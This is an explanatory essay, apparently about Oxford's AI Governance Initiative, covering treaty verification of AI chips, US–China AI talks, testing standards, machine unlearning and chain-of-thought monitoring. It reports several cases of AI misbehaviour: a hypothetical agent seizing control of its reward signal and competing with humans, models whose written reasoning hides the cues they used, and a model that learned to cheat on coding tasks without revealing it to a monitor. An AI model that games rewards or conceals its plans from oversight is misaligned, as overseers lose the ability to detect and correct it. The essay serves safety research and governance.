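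The other version puts devices in the network to record and commit to the traffic passing through. It works with old or untrusted chips. The chips inside a "pod", a group of dozens to hundreds that work together, may exchange too much data to record, so the devices would probably record only what enters and leaves each pod. Both versions need confidential computing in the neutral centre, so the network version still depends on trusted chips, but only in that one jointly guarded building. States could also run both versions at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

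### Where a cheat would look for gaps

These checks cover only the chips a state declares. Harack and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through intelligence work and by tracking chip sales. But they also assume that a state can spread its training over many small sites, which makes hidden chips harder to find because the state doesn't need one conspicuous building. They also consider a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's chips, and conclude only that the importance of the other 20% depends on the treaty's purpose.

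The inspected hardware may also be vulnerable to attack. Citing research by RAND, they warned that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. They knew of no public solution robust enough to protect a neutral data centre and called its feasibility a major crux for the whole field. The "yes" for data-centre rules after five years therefore depends on finding a way to secure such a centre.

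Data is harder to keep secret when the automatic test gives an unclear answer. A human expert could examine the data, but would remember it afterwards. The report suggests barring these experts from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. At the extreme, they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues thought unworkable in most cases.

The scheme is also hard to apply to AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because information can enter and leave through them. The report calls this problem potentially unresolvable. It leaves a serious gap in any treaty about how states use AI, since agents do much of their work through such tools, but it affects rules about training less.

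Harack and colleagues left open how expensive and difficult it would be to install network devices at scale. Their five-year estimate is an informed judgement about what a determined effort could achieve, counted from when governments decide to make that effort.

### How other researchers see it

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same month. They interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks: security features on chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, should be able to catch cheating on its own.

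Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but expected that states could get around the hardware layers until research made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soonest. Harack and colleagues agreed that such methods are quick to set up but didn't want a treaty to rely on them alone. Baker and colleagues also had an easier task, since they considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

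The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, had already published its own survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), in November 2024. It found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them if governments wanted an agreement badly enough. Inspections are probably the best answer to the five-year wait, because frightened governments could send inspectors into data centres now and accept that some secrets would leak.

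All three studies conclude that verification is possible in principle but that the work to make it practical is unfinished. Their conclusions are not independent, because Aaron Scher and Baker's co-author Miles Brundage also helped write the AIGI report.

By late 2026, companies were selling chips with confidential computing, but nobody appeared to have started building a neutral data centre. The Oxford Martin School was still hiring for its project on data-centre verification.

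### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Since the hardware won't be ready soon, the United States and China might begin with subjects that need less checking. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues looked for such subjects in existing documents from both countries in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), compares the risks each side worried about and the remedies it favoured, using more than 40 documents from governments and companies in the two countries.

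They found strong or moderate overlap on several risks, including unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. They also found overlap on remedies, including outside audits, licensing and using AI to improve safety.

The method shows that officials and companies in both countries use similar language, but not that either government would accept limits on itself, let alone foreign inspectors. The policy paper came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so the American documents it uses predate the current administration's policies. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, China may see proposed deals as a covert way to contain it, and hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires.

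Before the paper appeared, the US and Chinese governments had held one round of talks on AI and agreed to limit its role in controlling nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, Reuters reported in *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). This fits the overlap on cybersecurity that Siddiqui and colleagues had found, though both governments had many reasons of their own to worry about hackers.

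The talks took place that September as part of trade negotiations. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel is a modest way to prepare for emergencies. It needs no neutral data centre, because each side shares only what it chooses to report.

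The details were still missing two months later. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been technical conversations but he had nothing to announce. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

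Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026) that the US and China should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two countries agreed on such a duty, each would want to know whether the other's companies were complying.

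## Testing AI systems and setting standards for them

AIGI's technical researchers study how to determine whether a particular AI system is safe, who should test it and what standards it should meet. Treaty inspectors could confirm that a rival is complying without learning whether any particular system is safe. Osborne came to these questions through an argument about extinction, made a year before the initiative began.

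### Why a capable agent might take over its own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Osborne argued that certain sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning systems would probably make human survival impossible. Cohen was a doctoral student working with Osborne. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more of it.

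*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, retells their main example for general readers. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will raise the number by improving the world.

After a while, two explanations fit all the agent's data equally well. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

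The agent would also have to stop anyone from interfering, and it would always have reason to do more. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen said such an agent would still act to cut the risk to its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. More energy would always give it a little more protection, against asteroids as well as people, so it would compete with humans for the energy they need to grow food.

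Cohen went through six assumptions in the interview:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
- It doesn't start out treating the camera explanation as far less likely than the box explanation.
- Experiments cost it little.
- It has a wide enough range of actions that some course of action would let it take over the world.
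- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about the camera fails for some systems, such as the chess program in Cohen's example. The idea that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores the game, so the program would never use a move to test that theory. The assumption is more plausible when an agent's work already requires a detailed model of computers and cameras.

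Designers can also avoid the problem on purpose. An agent that maximises only its next few rewards has too little time for an experiment to be worthwhile. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote, looked for designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper. Cohen has since designed an agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning. In The Conversation, the researchers also suggested that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan far ahead in places where people live.

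Other researchers object that the argument misdescribes training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that trained models do not aim at reward. The interviewer compared training to breeding dogs, where the breeder picks the best dog from each litter and no dog ever learns that there was a prize. The example also fits language models poorly, because developers first train them to predict text and then use rewards to adjust them, and a model may receive no reward once it is in use.

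Cohen replied that an agent that has to work out new tasks as it goes must treat something it observes, such as a game score or a user's praise, as evidence of its goal, and could then tamper with that evidence. Cohen also doubted that any system could collect reward far better than people do without in some sense trying to. The reply is convincing for agents that learn their goals while operating, but weaker for a model whose training ends before release, because that model may have picked up habits that match reward only roughly. The 2022 paper gives good reason to avoid one kind of design, but its conclusion doesn't directly apply to a chatbot.

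### Osborne's evidence to Parliament

Osborne and Cohen appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023. Osborne told the MPs that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want", according to the transcript in the committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). To illustrate this, Osborne described a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog was soon rescuing children every other day, and people discovered that it was pushing them in.

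The dog's owner could have avoided this by rewarding something else. The problem in the 2022 paper is harder, because the agent tampers with the camera even though the magic box already displays the right number. The equivalent for the dog would be breaking into the butcher's shop.

Much of Osborne's evidence dealt with more immediate problems. Osborne said that all data reflects somebody's decision about what to measure, and that companies shouldn't be able to escape regulation by having a person rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. Osborne also criticised people who put off solving a problem because a future AI might solve it for them. Mind Foundry, a company Osborne co-founded, was helping the Scottish police process case reports, and Osborne contrasted such clerical uses with policing decisions that AI should never be involved in.

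Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* reported that Osborne compared AI to nuclear weapons and feared an arms race between countries. According to Computer Weekly, he also worried that big technology firms would drop safeguards to keep up with competitors.

Osborne told the MPs that AI was still very far from human-level intelligence. ChatGPT, for example, couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper using scissors and a sticking plaster. That example soon became outdated, which supports another point Osborne made at the hearing, that AI had repeatedly exceeded reasonable expectations.

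### From a rule to a working tool

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) surveyed the tools governments lacked for acting on these warnings. They say technical AI governance can show where governments need to step in, help them compare their options, or give them new options by making a rule enforceable.

Reuel and colleagues sorted the open problems into a table. The rows list capacities, or things that regulators or outside experts need to be able to do, and the columns list the parts of AI to which those capacities would apply. Each cell gives one example.

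| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic training data | Classify what chips are being used for | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study data privately | Provide compute to researchers | Let outsiders test models | Share records of use |
| Verification | Confirm what data a developer used | Confirm where chips are | Confirm a model's properties | Identify AI-generated content |
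| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Build tamper-proof hardware | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on models |

Two more capacities cut across the columns: translating policy goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole.

Governments want people to be able to recognise AI-generated content, but they could make rules for this before the technology is reliable. In 2023 and 2024 the EU, the G7, Britain and the United States all took an interest in watermarks, signals that people can't perceive but a detection program can. A regulator could require developers to add them, but the rule would work only if the watermarks survived when someone edited the text or cropped the image. Otherwise, plenty of AI-generated content would go undetected even if every developer complied. Reuel and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing methods were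 good enough or would keep working as AI improved. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under fairly general conditions, an attacker can remove any watermark by making many small changes that preserve quality.

Reuel and colleagues did not assume that every tool on their list is feasible, or that people should use them all together. Wide access to a model can make it less secure. Hardware that reveals a company's secret training run could also help a government spy on ordinary users.

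Some gaps have narrowed since 2024, but mostly on the legal side. Ziosi and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions. Those assessors still lack a good way to work, because tests that examine only a model's outputs miss some risks, while deeper access could expose the developer's secrets. Assessors also have to keep their test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) addresses this conflict. Researchers had proposed secure facilities, encrypted tests and contracts, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the problem of protecting both sides remained largely unexplored.

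### Who should write the tests

An AI company knows its own model best and has the most to gain from a good test result. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to manage this conflict and described four arrangements. A government can develop a test itself, work with contractors, give grants to independent groups, or leave the job to AI companies. The choice depends on factors such as conflicts of interest and the information and skills the test requires. Whoever writes a test may also run it, which makes the conflict worse.

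Designing a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus requires biologists as well as AI specialists. They need to know which steps stop amateurs from succeeding, and some of that knowledge is secret or too hazardous to publish. A company would also gain commercially if its model passed. These are reasons for a government to lead the work, with contractors supplying skills that officials lack. A test of whether a model invents quotations needs no secret information, so a government could give a university a grant to develop it.

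Trager had also worked on *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine systems of evaluation in other industries. It recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could carry out security audits and tests of outputs under public supervision. The paper suggested that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this, as nuclear safety does.

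That would make AI safety institutes the natural choice to run the most sensitive tests. The initiative's December 2024 paper, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, discussed their wider duties. But government bodies have no settled testing method to apply. The UK AI Security Institute described model evaluation as a "new and rapidly evolving science" and treated basic questions, such as when to test a system and for which risks, as open to discussion.

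AIGI's most direct involvement in regulation was through Ziosi, who served as a vice-chair for the EU code. The code is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the AI Standards Hub, Ziosi's working group dealt with identifying and assessing risks, including evaluations. Ziosi therefore helped lead the drafting of the part closest to AIGI's research, though many people contributed and it's hard to trace any one requirement to an AIGI paper.

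### What a test result leaves out

Ziosi later led *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which compares AI companies' methods with those of older industries. Safety engineers usually plan, identify risks, analyse them, decide which are acceptable and reduce the rest. Ziosi and colleagues looked for unsolved problems at each stage and sorted them into three types: disagreements among experts about the science, conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and failures to do what everyone agrees should be done.

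AI companies rely heavily on capability tests, which do not measure risk. In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A test might find that a model can write working attack software. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know how many criminals have access to the model, whether they could already buy similar software, and how well their targets defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to turn test results into estimates of risk.

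The capability score may be wrong. Testers sometimes underestimate what a model can do because they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Small changes in the wording of a question can also alter the result. More realistic tests, with many qualified participants, are slow and expensive, and in areas such as weapons they can be a security risk.

Outside testing doesn't automatically fix this. Ziosi and colleagues cited research by Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022) on early, nominally external audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Possible remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These remedies also matter for Stein and colleagues' proposal, because a private testing market would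 have the same weakness unless the public supervisor controlled who hired whom.

Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offered no solutions. They named the people best placed to work on each problem, but often so many that a regulator would have to narrow the list to decide whom to hold responsible. For the question of how far companies can rely on capability tests, for instance, they listed developers, researchers, outside evaluators, users and people affected by AI.

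### Removing knowledge and reading a model's reasoning

If a test finds that a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, developers can try to remove that knowledge through machine unlearning. Researchers first developed this technique mainly for privacy, to delete a person's data from a trained model. Barez and colleagues explained in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) why it is much harder to use on dangerous knowledge.

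Unlearning can delete a name and address from a model without much loss, but the chemistry behind a poison may also underlie a medicine, so removing it harms legitimate users. If developers remove only the most dangerous facts, the model may still be able to work out an answer from harmless ones. Unlearning can also interfere with other safeguards, for example if the model loses the knowledge it needs to recognise a dangerous request.

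It's also difficult to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only kept it out of the model's answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. The models then recovered other such facts that weren't in the retraining data, reaching 88% of their original accuracy. Someone who can download and retrain a model could do the same, so a regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's word that the knowledge is gone.

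Another hope is to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works through a problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argued that this reasoning can look convincing without reflecting the computation that produced the answer. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treated the chain of thought as an explanation of the model's behaviour.

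Experiments support their concern. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where models had used them. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

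Researchers still find a model's written reasoning useful for monitoring it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one AI model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

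Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for the monitor's success in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. On a hard enough task, a model needs the written steps as working memory, so a complicated plan will tend to appear there. They also warned that future training methods could end this tendency. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and Barez's, and the two positions are compatible. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug can't rely on the text, because the explanation has to be correct in that case. A company watching thousands of agents should still monitor it, because catching many of the bad plans is useful even if some are missed.

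### Whose standard, and how to measure it

Even a perfect test needs a standard of good behaviour, and people disagree about values. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Caputo, the initiative's legal researcher, proposed borrowing from law. Legislators write general rules, such as a duty to act fairly, that people with different values can accept partly because the wording is vague. Courts then apply the rules to disputes, and their decisions gradually establish what the rules require. For AI, rules could state broad principles, and a growing collection of decided cases could show a model how to apply them. People could agree on how a model should answer a request while disagreeing about why. The main difficulty is authority. Citizens accept a court's ruling partly because they accept the legal system behind it. AI companies, however, mostly write the rules for their own models, and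 a company that also chose the cases and the judges would have little claim to speak for anyone else.

In September 2026, Osborne and Barez wrote in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools were urgently needed to measure the safety of advanced AI. Others at Oxford had found serious faults in the existing ones. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare language models. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, many had unclear definitions or weak methods, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. A developer could therefore report a higher score for "reasoning" even if no one had defined the word or checked whether the difference was due to chance.

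Careful definitions and statistics would fix that fault, but models can also learn to perform well on tests without behaving well elsewhere. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this weakness is structural because the tests come from the same environment that shapes the models. If so, regulators will need to keep monitoring AI systems after release, when people use them in ways testers did not anticipate. That monitoring remains largely voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how people use their models.
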